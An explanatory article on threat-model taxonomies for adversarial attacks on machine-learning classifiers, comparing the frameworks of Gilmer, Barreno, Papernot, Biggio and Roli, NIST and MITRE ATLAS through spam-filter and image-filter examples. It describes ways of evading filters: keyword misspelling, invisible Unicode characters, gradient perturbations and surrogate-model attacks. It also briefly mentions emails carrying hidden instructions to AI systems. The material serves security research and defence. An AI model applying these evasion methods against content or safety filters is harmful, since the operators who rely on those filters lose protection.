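# Threat-model taxonomies for adversarial attacks: action space, constraints and attacker goals

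## What is a threat model for an attack on a machine-learning system?

An adversarial attack is an attempt to make a machine-learning system err by giving it an input designed for that purpose. A threat model describes the attack that a defender is preparing for. It covers what the attacker wants, what the attacker knows about the system, which inputs the attacker can submit, what limits those inputs must respect, and whether the attacker or the defender moves first. Researchers have proposed several taxonomies of threat models because the attackers they have in mind differ widely, from spammers and malware authors to scientists probing an image model for weaknesses.

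Most of this research concerns classifiers, which are programs that give each input a label from a fixed list. One example is a filter that labels pictures uploaded to a website as "safe" or "not safe for work". The filter receives each picture as a list of numbers for the brightness of its pixels (one per pixel, or three if the picture is in colour). It uses these numbers to compute a probability for each label, then picks the more likely one. To train the filter, its developers gave it many pictures with their correct labels, and a training algorithm adjusted the filter's internal numbers, called parameters, until it labelled most of the pictures correctly. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) describes a commercial filter of this kind, which the company Clarifai sold as an online service.

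The usual test of a classifier is its accuracy, the share of pictures it labels correctly when they are drawn at random from the same source as the training pictures. An uploader with a forbidden picture instead looks for a picture that the filter gets wrong. Goodfellow (2018) points out in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* that the uploader can then send that picture every time. A filter with 99% accuracy may therefore fail on everything he sends.

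### Two definitions of an adversarial example

Broadly defined, an adversarial example is any input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. The wording goes back to OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017). Gilmer, Adams and colleagues adopted it in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), arguing that what matters about such an input is who supplied it. Goodfellow, who coined the term, adds that an error is a departure from the correct answer, which may differ from a human's answer because people fall for illusions too. He also counts failed attempts, since otherwise the error rate on adversarial examples would be 100% by definition and nobody could measure a defence.

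Under the older, narrow definition, which is still common, an adversarial example is made by slightly changing an input that the model had handled correctly. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) gives a version in which the attacker also chooses the wrong answer. Given an input x and any label t, the attacker finds a new input similar to x that the model classifies as t.

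The narrow definition leaves out many adversarial examples. Goodfellow once photographed an apple inside a mesh bag, and a state-of-the-art vision model returned only the tag "material". The photo is an adversarial example in the broad sense because he deliberately looked for a confusing setting, but he had not altered an existing picture. Spammers who put advertisements into images to get past a filter compose the whole image from scratch, so, as Gilmer and colleagues note, there is no original to measure a change against. The narrow definition also excludes the uploader who crops his picture heavily and adds a wide border, because the change is too large. For questions of security, the broad definition is better, because the website ends up hosting the forbidden picture regardless of these differences.

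Both definitions concern inputs that reach a model after training. An attacker may also tamper with the training pictures ("poisoning") or copy the model by studying its answers ("model theft"). These are separate kinds of attack, although a stolen copy can help the attacker design adversarial examples.

### The parts of a threat model

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) lists the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities as the parts of a threat model. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) defines knowledge as what the attacker has access to or knows about, and capability as what the attacker can alter. Gilmer and colleagues replace the loose idea of capability with an action space and the constraints on it, and they add the order in which the attacker and defender act.

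**Goal.** In a targeted attack, the attacker wants a particular wrong label, such as "dog" for a photo of a cat. In an untargeted attack, any wrong label will do. A burglar facing a door with face recognition needs a targeted attack, because being mistaken for another stranger would not open the door. With only two labels, each input has just one possible wrong label, so the distinction disappears, but the direction of the error still matters. Carlini and colleagues observe that defenders against malware may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless. Gilmer and colleagues equate the attacker's success with a labelling error, but they note that this misses what is important about the system's security if the attacker can more easily achieve the same end without one.

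**Knowledge.** A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters. A black-box attacker does not, but can usually submit inputs and see the outputs. Black-box attackers can differ greatly in how much of the output they see. Ilyas and colleagues tested three cases on a classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using targeted attacks that could change each pixel value by at most 5% of its range. An attacker who saw the probabilities of all labels succeeded on 99.2% of pictures, with a median of 11,550 queries. One who saw only the top label and its score succeeded on 93.6%, with 49,624 queries. One who saw only the top label succeeded on 90%, but needed about 2.7 million. Hiding the scores made the attack more expensive without making the classifier more accurate on the pictures that fool it. Clarifai charged at least $2.40 per thousand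 queries after the first 2,500, so at that price the first attack would have cost about $22 and the last about $6,500.

Some attackers send no queries and instead train their own model and design adversarial examples against it, since these often fool other models too. Partly for this reason, Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume a white-box attacker. They cite Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows its design. A defender may keep a small secret, such as a key or fresh random numbers, if it is easy to replace and queries cannot reveal it. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) describes the white-box setting as the most common in evaluations because it permits the strongest attacks.

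**Action space and constraints.** The action space is the set of inputs that the attacker is allowed and able to submit. It depends heavily on whether the attacker must modify a starting input and, if so, who chose that input. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five action spaces, ranging from changes that no human could detect to any input at all. The attacker's tools, the physical world (a disguise has to be wearable) and people who may be watching add further constraints.

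A threat model specifies who moves first. Either the attacker commits to a method and the defender trains against it, or the defender commits first and the attacker adapts. Goodfellow thinks the defender usually wins when the attacker goes first, but that defending is extremely difficult when the order is reversed. White-box studies imply that the defender goes first, even when they do not mention it.

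For the photo filter, a complete threat model could be as follows. The uploader wants one specific forbidden picture to receive the label "safe". He sees the label but no score, and he pays for each query. He may change the picture in any way that leaves the person in it recognisable. The company has already trained its filter and will not retrain it this month. If he may use any forbidden picture, his task becomes easier, and a defence that was adequate before may no longer be enough.

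### The standard rules

Most published defences assume a much more specific attacker. The attacker receives an input x, drawn at random from the data, with correct label y, and adds a change δ to it. The loss L is a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label. The attacker's problem is then to

maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖p ≤ ε.

Here ε is a fixed budget and ‖δ‖p, the lp norm, measures the size of the change. This is the untargeted form. In the targeted form, the attacker instead minimizes the loss for the chosen wrong label.

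Three norms are common. The l0 norm is the number of pixels that changed, though mathematically it is not a true norm. The l2 norm is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The l∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. For example, a grey picture of four pixels, with brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white), could be x = (0.20, 0.50, 0.50, 0.80). Two possible changes to x compare as follows.

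| Change δ | Altered picture | l0 | l2 | l∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.03, −0.03, 0.03, −0.03) | (0.23, 0.47, 0.53, 0.77) | 4 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| (0, 0, 0.40, 0) | (0.20, 0.50, 0.90, 0.80) | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

An l∞ budget of 0.03 permits the first change and forbids the second. An l0 budget of one pixel does the opposite.

Suppose a toy filter computes the score 2x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ − 2x₄ and blocks any picture whose score is below zero. The original scores −0.20, so the filter blocks it. The first change raises the score to +0.04 and the second raises it to +1.00, so both get the picture through. No other change within an l∞ budget of 0.03 raises the score more than the first, which moves every pixel by the full 0.03 in the direction that raises the score. With a budget of 0.02, the same method raises the score by only 0.16, to −0.04, and the picture stays blocked.

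*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses this arithmetic to explain why tiny changes have large effects. If a picture has n numbers and the average size of a weight is m, the attacker can shift the score by εmn. In the toy filter that is 0.03 × 2 × 4 = 0.24. With the same average weight and the 3,072 numbers of a small colour photograph (32 by 32 pixels), it is about 184, because many more changes of the same size add up. A neural network has no fixed weight for each pixel, so the attacker computes the gradient, which shows whether raising or lowering each pixel would increase the loss, and changes every pixel by ε in that direction in a single step. A stronger method, projected gradient descent, takes many small steps and returns to the permitted region whenever a step leaves it.

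### How these rules became the default

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the smallest change to an image, measured by l2 norm, that would make a network give it a label of their choosing. For every sample they tried, on all the networks they studied, they found an altered image that was hard to tell from the original. In one set of examples, the network AlexNet labelled assorted photographs correctly before the change and labelled all of them "ostrich" after it. Random noise was far less harmful. On handwritten digits, noise strong enough to make the digits hardly readable left accuracy at 51%, while designed changes about one-sixteenth as strong reduced it to zero. Much of the later literature adopted the paper's view of an attack as a small change to a given image.

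Goodfellow and colleagues reversed the search by fixing the size of the change and maximising the loss, and they argued for measuring that size with the l∞ norm. Digital pictures often store each pixel in 8 bits, which discards anything finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a sensible classifier should not react to smaller differences. This argument covers only very small budgets. In their experiments on handwritten digits they allowed ε = 0.25, which gave one simple classifier an error rate of 99.9%. They justified this larger budget on the grounds that the digits are nearly pure black and white and people can still read them.

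Easier labelling probably did more to keep the rules in place. To test a classifier on arbitrary pictures, a person has to label each one, which is slow and costly, but a picture close enough to a labelled one can inherit its label. Goodfellow says this is the purpose of the norm limit, and calls the result a toy game that is useful for basic research but does not model real attacks. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned the game into a training objective: choose the parameters θ that minimise the average, over the data, of the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all permitted δ. In a 2018 survey of defence papers, Gilmer and colleagues found well over fifty that used the same rules. They also doubted that the lp norms capture what people notice.

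The usual measure of robustness is robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. Ideally the attack would try every permitted δ, but Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) explain in *RobustBench* that computing robust accuracy exactly is generally intractable. Researchers instead run the best attacks they have. Because a better attack might succeed where these fail, published robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value. The bound can be very loose. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 proposed defences that later tests showed to be weaker than originally reported.

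RobustBench, a public leaderboard, reduces the problem by running the same set of four attacks, called AutoAttack, on every model. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, it limits the attacker's changes to 8/255 in the l∞ norm or 0.5 in the l2 norm. Mądry and colleagues reached 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 2017 under an l∞ limit, and by 2021 the leader of the l∞ table had reached 66.56%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined models from the same table, and the most robust of them reaches 75.28%. That model classifies 93.6% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier. Later attacks were generally stronger than earlier ones, so the progress is real, but the best of these models still misclassifies about a quarter of the test pictures when an attacker may shift each colour value by up to about 3% of its range.

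### Why a defence needs a stated threat model

The toy filter withstands every attack on its four-pixel picture at an l∞ budget of 0.02 and fails at 0.03, so calling it "robust" without stating a budget is neither true nor false. Carlini and colleagues argue that without a threat model, a claim of defence is often either impossible or trivial to refute. If the defender has set no limits, a critic can replace the whole picture or tamper with the model's parameters and claim to have broken the defence. A defender who may set the limits afterwards can choose them to exclude every successful attack. Carlini and colleagues also expect attackers to keep to the stated threat model. If a defence is claimed to withstand changes of l2 norm up to 1.5, a successful attack with a small l∞ norm but an l2 norm above 1.5 is worth publishing, but it does not refute the claim.

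For the same reason, scores from different threat models cannot be compared directly. The robust models in Bunzel's comparison average 76.36% on CIFAR-10 under the l2 budget and 53.44% under the l∞ budget. The two groups contain different models, and Bunzel considers the l2 budget the weaker threat, so the gap does not show that the first group is better built. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, applies the rule to robots, where the success rates of a hidden trigger planted during training and a sticker that degrades performance measure different risks.

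Carlini and colleagues nevertheless defend work under the standard rules. They accept that a model robust to small lp changes may not be robust to realistic attackers, but think a model that fails under small changes will almost certainly fail under realistic ones too. This holds for an attacker who controls the exact pixel values of an upload, since he can make the small change as well as many others. The inference is weaker for an attacker who has to print the picture and hold it up to a camera, because the print and the lens may blur a 3% change before the image reaches the model.

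## How have frameworks sorted attacks by goal, knowledge and capability?

*Wild Patterns*, a 2018 review by Biggio and Roli, dates the start of adversarial machine learning to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, followed by Lowd and Meek, showed that a few careful changes to a spam email could get it past a simple filter and leave it readable. This was about ten years before altered photographs made the subject popular. The main frameworks for sorting attacks come from this security tradition, but they were designed for different purposes. Classifying the same spammer in each framework makes the differences easier to see.

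### A spammer and a filter

Suppose a filter gives every word a score and blocks any message that totals 4 or more. "Discount" scores 3, "watch" scores 2, "meeting" and "attached" score −1 each, and words the filter has never seen score 0. An email offering a "discount watch" scores 5, so the filter blocks it. The spammer can get past the filter by writing "disc0unt" instead, which lowers the total to 2, or by keeping the offer as it is and adding "meeting" and "attached", which lowers it to 3.

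Real spammers have used both tricks. In 2005, according to Biggio and Roli, they also began putting the whole text inside an attached image. Filter makers responded with software that reads text in images, and spammers then added noise to the images. Microsoft (2026) describes a newer trick in which phishing emails use invisible characters to disguise keywords from the filter without the reader noticing. The characters come from a little-used block of Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every text character. Microsoft's team came across the trick while looking for emails with hidden instructions to AI systems.

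The spammer in this example cannot change the filter's training data. He knows that the filter scores words but does not know the scores. He has an email account behind the same filter, so he can send himself test messages and see whether they arrive. He may word his offer however he likes, as long as readers understand it and can find his shop.

### Influence, specificity and violation

When Barreno, Nelson and colleagues wrote *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), engineers were adding learning algorithms to intrusion detectors, programs that watch network traffic for break-ins. The researchers wanted to know whether an attacker could get a particular break-in past such a detector, or make it so unreliable that its administrators would switch it off. They sorted attacks along three axes, which *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) refined.

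The influence axis separates causative attacks, which tamper with the training data, from exploratory attacks, which leave training alone and exploit errors the trained classifier already makes. The specificity axis runs from targeted attacks, which concern one particular input, to indiscriminate attacks, which concern any input from a broad class. The third axis is the security violation. An integrity attack gets harmful inputs through the filter (false negatives), while an availability attack stops the system from serving legitimate users, usually by blocking harmless inputs (false positives). Two options on each axis give eight classes of attack.

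The spammer's attack is an exploratory integrity attack, and the 2010 paper uses almost the same case as its standard example. The attack is targeted if he needs one particular message to get through, and indiscriminate if he has several campaigns and will send whichever gets through. He could make it causative by influencing what the filter learns beforehand. For example, Barreno and colleagues rearrange the sales pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" into "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that only checks which words occur cannot distinguish the two, so if it learns that the second message is harmless, it will later accept the first.

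The axes also determine the rules of a game. In the exploratory version, the defender chooses a training algorithm H, and the attacker then chooses a procedure for generating inputs. The defender trains a classifier f = H(X) on data X. The attacker uses what he knows about X and f to produce a set of inputs E, and the defender's total cost is

Σ C(x, f(x), y), summed over all (x, y) in E,

where C is the cost of giving the label f(x) to an input x whose true label is y. In the causative version, the attacker also chooses how to influence X. The influence axis therefore determines which moves the attacker has, and the other two axes determine the shape of C.

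The attacker's knowledge is not one of the axes. Barreno and colleagues assume that he knows the training algorithm and often some of the training data, because they would rather overestimate than underestimate him. They also assume that he can generally submit any input, though they add that many settings restrict him severely. For spam, they mention that a heavily disguised advertisement may sell less, but none of the three axes covers this restriction. Huang, Joseph and colleagues return to this problem in *Adversarial Machine Learning* and discuss application-specific factors that limit what an attacker can do.

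### Adding the attacker's knowledge

*SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2018) examines where an attacker can intervene in a complete system, of which the model is only one part. In a self-driving car, for example, a camera photographs a road sign, software converts the photograph into numbers, the model computes a probability for each kind of sign, and the car brakes. An attacker may interfere at any of these steps. The paper also considers how far a defender can trust data owners, system builders, users and outsiders.

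They rank attackers by their access and information. For attacks on a trained model, the weakest attacker has black-box access and the strongest knows both the model's architecture (its general design) and its parameters. For attacks on training, attackers from weakest to strongest can read some of the data, add data, modify existing data, or change the learning algorithm. The attacker's goal is to violate confidentiality, integrity or availability, the three traditional concerns of computer security, or a fourth, privacy. The spammer is an outsider with black-box access who attacks integrity. He sends test messages, so this is an oracle attack, in which the attacker learns about a model from its outputs on chosen inputs.

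This ranking largely leaves out how freely an attacker can choose his inputs. An insider who knows every word score but can change only one character of a fixed text could do worse than an outsider who knows no scores but can write anything.

Biggio and Roli wanted to help designers simulate attacks before putting a system into use. They describe the attacker's goal by the security violation (integrity, availability or privacy), the attack specificity and the error specificity. The last two separate two meanings of the word "targeted". Attack specificity covers the choice of input, which is what Barreno and colleagues mean by the word. Error specificity covers the choice of wrong label, which is what the word commonly means in research on image classifiers. A spam filter with two labels has only one wrong label for each input, so only the choice of input matters.

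Biggio and Roli write the attacker's knowledge as θ = (D, X, f, w), where D is the training data, X the set of features (the measurements the classifier uses), f the learning algorithm and w the trained parameters. An attacker who lacks one of these can substitute an estimate. The spammer can collect emails similar to the training data, label them by sending them through the filter, and train a surrogate, or stand-in for the filter, on them. Biggio and Roli doubt that any attacker has zero knowledge, because he at least knows what the system is for and must have some idea of which changes could affect its output. In their example, adding code that never runs to a malicious program achieves nothing against a detector that judges programs by what they do when they run.

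In Biggio and Roli's framework, capability includes both the attacker's influence on the data and the constraints on changing it. The attacker starts with a set of samples Dc and can turn them only into samples in Φ(Dc), the space of possible modifications. For malware, Φ might allow the counts of certain instructions to rise but not fall, because adding instructions can leave the program working while removing them may break it. Among these early frameworks, this one comes closest to stating which inputs are allowed. However, Biggio and Roli leave Φ to be defined for each application, and they assume that the attacker has initial samples to modify. A spammer who writes every message from scratch has none. Φ could include every possible email to cover this case, but then it would not constrain the attacker.

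### Separating the attacker from the attack

Assion, Schlicht and colleagues (2019), who worked for the company neurocat and for Volkswagen, proposed a new taxonomy in *The Attack Generator* because they wanted large, varied sets of attacks for testing the vision systems of self-driving cars. Researchers were publishing attacks one at a time, each designed for a fixed threat model. Assion and colleagues therefore separated the threat model from the attack strategy, which covers the model and data attackers use to design the attack and how they search for a good input.

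The spammer's threat model includes label-only black-box knowledge, since he sees whether a message arrives but not its score. He might train a surrogate filter and design messages against it, or send variants to his own account until one arrives. A filter that stops the messages designed on the surrogate may still miss those found by trial and error, even though the threat model is the same.

Many of their categories suit road scenes better than email. An attacker may want the vision system to always report an empty street, to leave out only the pedestrians, or to show pedestrians as smaller and therefore farther away. The attacker may design a change for a single image, for a type of situation such as snowy roads, or for almost any image.

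Assion and colleagues also list imperceptibility among the attacker's goals, because they regard it as a basic premise of an adversarial perturbation. It can mean that the change is small in an lp norm or another measure of similarity, that the output looks plausible to a person, or that detection software finds nothing wrong. This goal doesn't suit the spammer well, because his readers never see an original email to compare with the one they receive. He has a reason to hide a change only if hiding it helps him sell watches.

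In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues divided attack strategies into much finer components. They combined four loss functions, three saliency maps (rules for choosing which input numbers to change), three norms, four optimisation methods and two optional steps, which gives 4 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 576 attacks, 568 of them new. In tests on seven datasets, the relative performance of the attacks depended heavily on the kind of data and the threat model. All 576 attacks measure the change to a given input with an lp norm, so they don't cover the spammer's freedom to write a new message.

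### The frameworks in use now

The United States National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft taxonomy, *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning*, in 2019. Its current successor is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST AI 100-2 E2025), by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025). It aims to give people in machine learning and computer security a common vocabulary. NIST lists no newer edition on the report's web page, but since June 2025 it has warned there of an error on page x, where the index of attacks begins.

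The report has separate taxonomies for predictive AI, such as classifiers, and generative AI, which produces content such as text and images. Both include attacks on availability, integrity and privacy. The generative taxonomy adds misuse, in which an attacker gets around the protections developers built into a model against harmful use. The index also lists supply-chain attacks beside these objectives, though a supply chain is a route into a system that an attacker could use for several purposes.

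For predictive AI, Vassilev and colleagues distinguish six attacker capabilities: control of training data, control of model parameters, control of test data, control of source code, query access to the model, and "label limit", which restricts the attacker's control over training labels. The spammer's attack is black-box evasion, an integrity violation that he carries out through query access. The report defines evasion as modifying test samples into adversarial examples that are similar to the originals. A spam email written from scratch serves the same purpose but does not meet this definition.

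MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains a different kind of framework for security teams. *ATLAS* (2020), short for Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems, groups the steps of an attack by purpose. Version 2026.07 has 16 of these purposes, called tactics, which range from gathering information about a target to damaging it, and each has techniques for achieving it. MITRE labels techniques by maturity as feasible, demonstrated or realised, and Cunningham (2026) mentions a new filter that sorts them by this label.

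The spammer fits the ATLAS tactic Defense Evasion, which covers attempts to avoid detection by security software that uses AI. His test account falls under AI Model Access, and designing the message under AI Attack Staging. ATLAS also has a tactic called Persistence, but it refers to keeping a foothold in a system after restarts or changed passwords, not to how long an attack remains usable before defenders detect and block it.

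An attack on an email filter sold by the security company ProofPoint shows how such a classification works. The filter scored each word and treated a message as spam if its total was too low. APromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion*, a copy of the ATLAS record, describes how researchers at Silent Break Security built an imitation of the filter, studied it, and used what they learned to write malicious emails that the real filter let through. The record's tactics include AI Model Access, Discovery and AI Attack Staging. AVID, another public database, classifies the same case as an adversarial example used against a deployed system. The ATLAS record is more useful to someone who wants to interrupt the attack, since it shows the preparations before the email. Neither set of labels shows how far the researchers could change an email before it stopped serving its purpose.

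The entries for the watch spammer compare as follows.

| Framework | Entry for the spammer | What the entry leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Barreno and colleagues | Exploratory integrity attack, targeted or indiscriminate | His knowledge of the filter, and which emails he may send |
| Papernot and colleagues | Black-box attack on integrity, after training | Which emails he may send, and whether he needs a particular one to arrive |
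| Biggio and Roli | Integrity violation with limited knowledge and no control over training, using emails in Φ | The contents of Φ |
| Assion and colleagues | Label-only black-box attack through direct digital input, with the strategy listed separately | The sale he wants to make, and any place for a message without an original |
| Vassilev and colleagues | Predictive AI, integrity violation, black-box evasion through query access | Which emails he may send |
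| MITRE | AI Model Access, AI Attack Staging and Defense Evasion | Which emails he may send, and whether any one will do |

### How the goal changes what counts as success

Suppose two filters each receive 1,000 spam emails and 1,000 legitimate ones. Filter A lets 50 spam emails through and blocks one legitimate email. Filter B lets only 5 spam emails through but blocks 100 legitimate ones. Filter A has the higher accuracy, 97.5% against 94.8%. A spammer who is happy to get any message through prefers A, where he succeeds ten times as often. A dishonest merchant who wants a competitor to lose customers' orders prefers B. A spammer who needs one particular message to arrive can learn very little from these totals, because he only cares what the filter does with that message.

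An attacker who accepts any error also has more chances to succeed. If each of 20 spam campaigns has an independent 5% chance of getting past a filter, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, compared with 5% for a spammer who must send one specific campaign. Similarly, with ten labels, an attacker who accepts any mistake has nine wrong labels available, while one who needs a specific mistake has only one. Robust accuracy measured under an untargeted attack counts any of the nine as a failure, so it can make a model look more vulnerable than it is to an attacker who needs a particular label.

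The attacker's goal can also affect the choice of defence. Barreno and colleagues suggested in 2006 that a defender might add some randomness to the boundary between accepted and rejected inputs. A small shift in the boundary could change the label of the one input a targeted attacker cares about, but an indiscriminate attacker can use another input. Barreno and colleagues described their proposed defences as speculative and noted that randomness would also increase the classifier's ordinary error rate.

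Attackers who want false alarms usually need to tamper with the training data. In the 2010 paper, an attacker sends emails that combine spam with ordinary words, so that a filter trained on them starts to block normal mail. Barreno and colleagues found few attacks that caused false alarms in a learning component without tampering with its training. They suspected that attackers without access to the training data have easier ways to disrupt a service.

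"Availability" has also changed its meaning, which makes results harder to compare. In 2006 it meant so many false positives and false negatives that the system became unusable. By 2010 the emphasis was on false positives. Vassilev and colleagues now include any deliberate disruption of timely and reliable access, such as energy-latency attacks, which use inputs that require unusually heavy computation. These attacks can succeed without causing any wrong labels, as can privacy attacks, where the attacker wants information about the training data or the model.

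### Capability without a list of allowed inputs

Most of these frameworks describe what the attacker knows or can reach. Papernot and colleagues rank the attacker's access and information, Vassilev and colleagues list the parts of the system he controls, and Assion and colleagues distinguish digital from physical input. An analyst can fill in all of these entries without knowing which inputs the attacker may submit.

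Two spammers can have the same goal and knowledge but differ in how freely they can change their emails. One has a client who insists that readers see a fixed text, so he can only insert invisible characters like those in the phishing emails that Microsoft found. The other, the watch seller, can write anything that brings readers to his shop. Both would have the same entries in every framework in the table, except that a careful analyst using Biggio and Roli's framework would define a different Φ for each. A rule that blocks emails containing those invisible characters would stop only the first spammer, so the defender cannot tell from the shared entries whether the rule is enough.

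General frameworks have good reason to leave open which inputs an attacker may use. Assion and colleagues point out that what counts as a realistic threat depends heavily on the application, and no general catalogue could list the allowed inputs for spam, malware and road signs alike. A security team can record an incident in ATLAS without such a list, but a developer who claims that a defence works needs one. Gilmer and colleagues' five action spaces offer a general way to describe the allowed inputs.

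## What kinds of input can the attacker submit?

Of the two spammers, only the one with the fixed text has a starting point that he must modify. Gilmer and colleagues base their taxonomy of action spaces on this difference. Their five action spaces differ in whether the attacker must accept a starting point that someone else chose, and in what must be true of the input he finally submits.

| Action space | Must the attacker work from a given original? | What must be true of the result? |
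|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Yes | A person comparing it with the original can detect no difference |
| Content-preserving perturbation | Yes | It keeps the content of the original |
| Non-suspicious input | No | A person would take it for a genuine input |
| Content-constrained input | No | It carries a required kind of content or performs a required function |
| Unconstrained input | No | Nothing |

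Gilmer and colleagues present these as salient cases rather than as a complete list, and at least one useful combination is missing from it.

### Why the starting point matters

Suppose a classifier labels 99% of ordinary photographs correctly. An attacker who receives one photograph at random will usually have to change it to cause an error, because the classifier probably labels it correctly. An attacker who can choose from 10,000 ordinary photographs has about 100 that the classifier already mislabels, and can submit any of these unchanged.

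Gilmer and colleagues searched Twitter for pictures that had fooled Not Hotdog, a phone app that reports whether a picture contains a hot dog. They found pictures of a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot dog costume, among others. The people who posted them presumably had no special knowledge of machine learning and only needed to be able to choose what to photograph.

*Analyzing Adversarial Examples* (Fenaux and Kerschbaum, 2024) calls an adversarial example "grounded" if the attacker made it from a harmless sample. According to the paper, researchers long studied mainly indistinguishable and content-preserving perturbations, which are both grounded, and only recently extended their work to non-suspicious and content-constrained inputs.

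The definitions of both kinds of perturbation start with a random draw from the data. This is convenient for researchers, but few real attackers have a random original. Someone who wants to stream tonight's boxing match illegally has to start with that match. Like the attacker in the definitions, he cannot swap his original for an easier one, but a defence's average performance on random videos may be a poor guide to how it handles this match.

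### One photograph in five action spaces

Suppose a website's classifier correctly labels a photograph of a tabby cat on a red sofa as "cat". The attacker wants the classifier to make a mistake.

An attacker limited to **indistinguishable perturbations** is given a photograph and can make only changes that a person could not detect when comparing the two versions side by side. For example, he might raise or lower each colour value by 1/255. Gilmer and colleagues also allow a looser version, in which people may notice the difference with some probability. They give no scenario for this action space because they could not find a real system that an attacker would have to attack this way.

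With **content-preserving perturbations**, the attacker must start from a given photograph, such as one of a cat on a sofa, but he may change it as visibly as he likes if it clearly still shows the same cat. He can crop it, tilt it, tint it green, add a wide border or draw lines across the sofa. Similarly, someone illegally streaming a boxing match can alter the video to evade an automated system that tries to match it against the copyrighted broadcast. Viewers will put up with odd cropping or a large background around the picture as long as they can enjoy the fight.

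An attacker restricted to **non-suspicious inputs** may submit any picture that a person would take for a real photograph. It does not have to show the tabby and could show a different cat, a dog or the empty sofa. In one scenario, the attacker targets a home voice assistant with a voicemail or television advertisement that sounds innocent to the people in the room but makes the device unlock a security system or buy something. In another, cameras at a restricted area compare every visitor's face with a blacklist, and a group of people on the list try to get in. Guards watch for suspicious behaviour and covered faces, but they do not know what everyone on the list looks like. Members of the group may wear any disguise that looks like a real and mostly uncovered face, and the group succeeds if any of them gets in.

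If the required content is a cat, a **content-constrained input** can show any cat in any style, including a cartoon or a crude collage. Spam is content-constrained because the spammer can write any message that delivers an advertisement. So is a picture uploaded by a troll who wants to get any objectionable image onto a social network. Malware is the payload-constrained version, in which the program has to carry out its harmful function and human perception may play no part.

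Finally, an attacker with an **unconstrained** action space may submit anything, including coloured static that the classifier labels "cat". For example, a thief might try to unlock a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face. Nobody is watching, so what he holds up to the camera does not have to look like a face to a person. Gilmer and colleagues cite a reported attack of this kind on the iPhone X.

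In this taxonomy, the spammer with the fixed text makes content-preserving perturbations and the watch seller submits content-constrained inputs.

### Which spaces contain which

The table uses seven pictures to show how the spaces fit together. Each row lists the spaces that permit a picture when the starting point is the tabby photograph and the required content is "a cat".

| Picture | Indistinguishable | Content-preserving | Non-suspicious | Content-constrained | Unconstrained |
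|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tabby with colour values changed by 1/255 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The tabby, neatly cropped | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The tabby with lines scribbled over the sofa | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| An ordinary photograph of another cat | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Another cat, with scribbles | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| An ordinary photograph of a dog | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
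| Coloured static | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Four of the columns form a chain. Let x be the tabby photograph, I(x) the pictures indistinguishable from it, P(x) the pictures that preserve its content, C all pictures of cats, and U all possible pictures. Then

I(x) ⊂ P(x) ⊂ C ⊂ U.

Gilmer and colleagues treat the step from I(x) to P(x) as true by definition, because a change that nobody can detect cannot have removed content that people see. The step from P(x) to C holds only if the original already has the required content. A cropped copy of the tabby photograph would meet a requirement for a picture of a cat, but not one for an advertisement for watches.

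Modified malware must still run its payload, and a change that people cannot see may prevent that. Someone looking at a program's icon and name cannot tell that one byte of the file has changed, but that change may stop the program from running.

The set of non-suspicious inputs, N, includes I(x) if the original looks genuine, because a person who cannot tell the altered picture from the original has no new reason to doubt it. N only partly overlaps with the content-preserving and content-constrained sets, so it does not fit into the chain. The scribbled tabby is in both of those sets but not in N, because it has kept its content but looks odd. The dog is in N because it looks genuine, but it is in neither of the other sets because it is not a cat.

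Attacks that make substantial changes can easily fall outside N, even when they are designed to stay inside both P(x) and N. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) tested six attacks that alter colours or details of a photograph and are supposed to keep its content without looking artificial. It asked 346 people to rate pictures from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Across the six experiments, the unaltered photographs averaged between +0.59 and +1.03, and the altered ones between −1.69 and −0.52. The study does not establish that every altered picture kept its content, since participants rated only how modified the pictures looked, and one of the attacks produced pictures that only vaguely resembled the originals.

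### Combinations without a name

Fazlija and colleagues call their pictures "unrestricted adversarial examples", a term easily confused with unconstrained inputs. In their definition, the attacker starts from a given photograph that the model labels correctly. People must still give the altered version the same label and rate it, on average, about as real as the originals. These two requirements limit the change, although no lp norm does. The allowed inputs are the overlap of P(x) and N, a combination that Gilmer and colleagues do not name. It suits an attacker who must use one particular picture and get it past a wary viewer.

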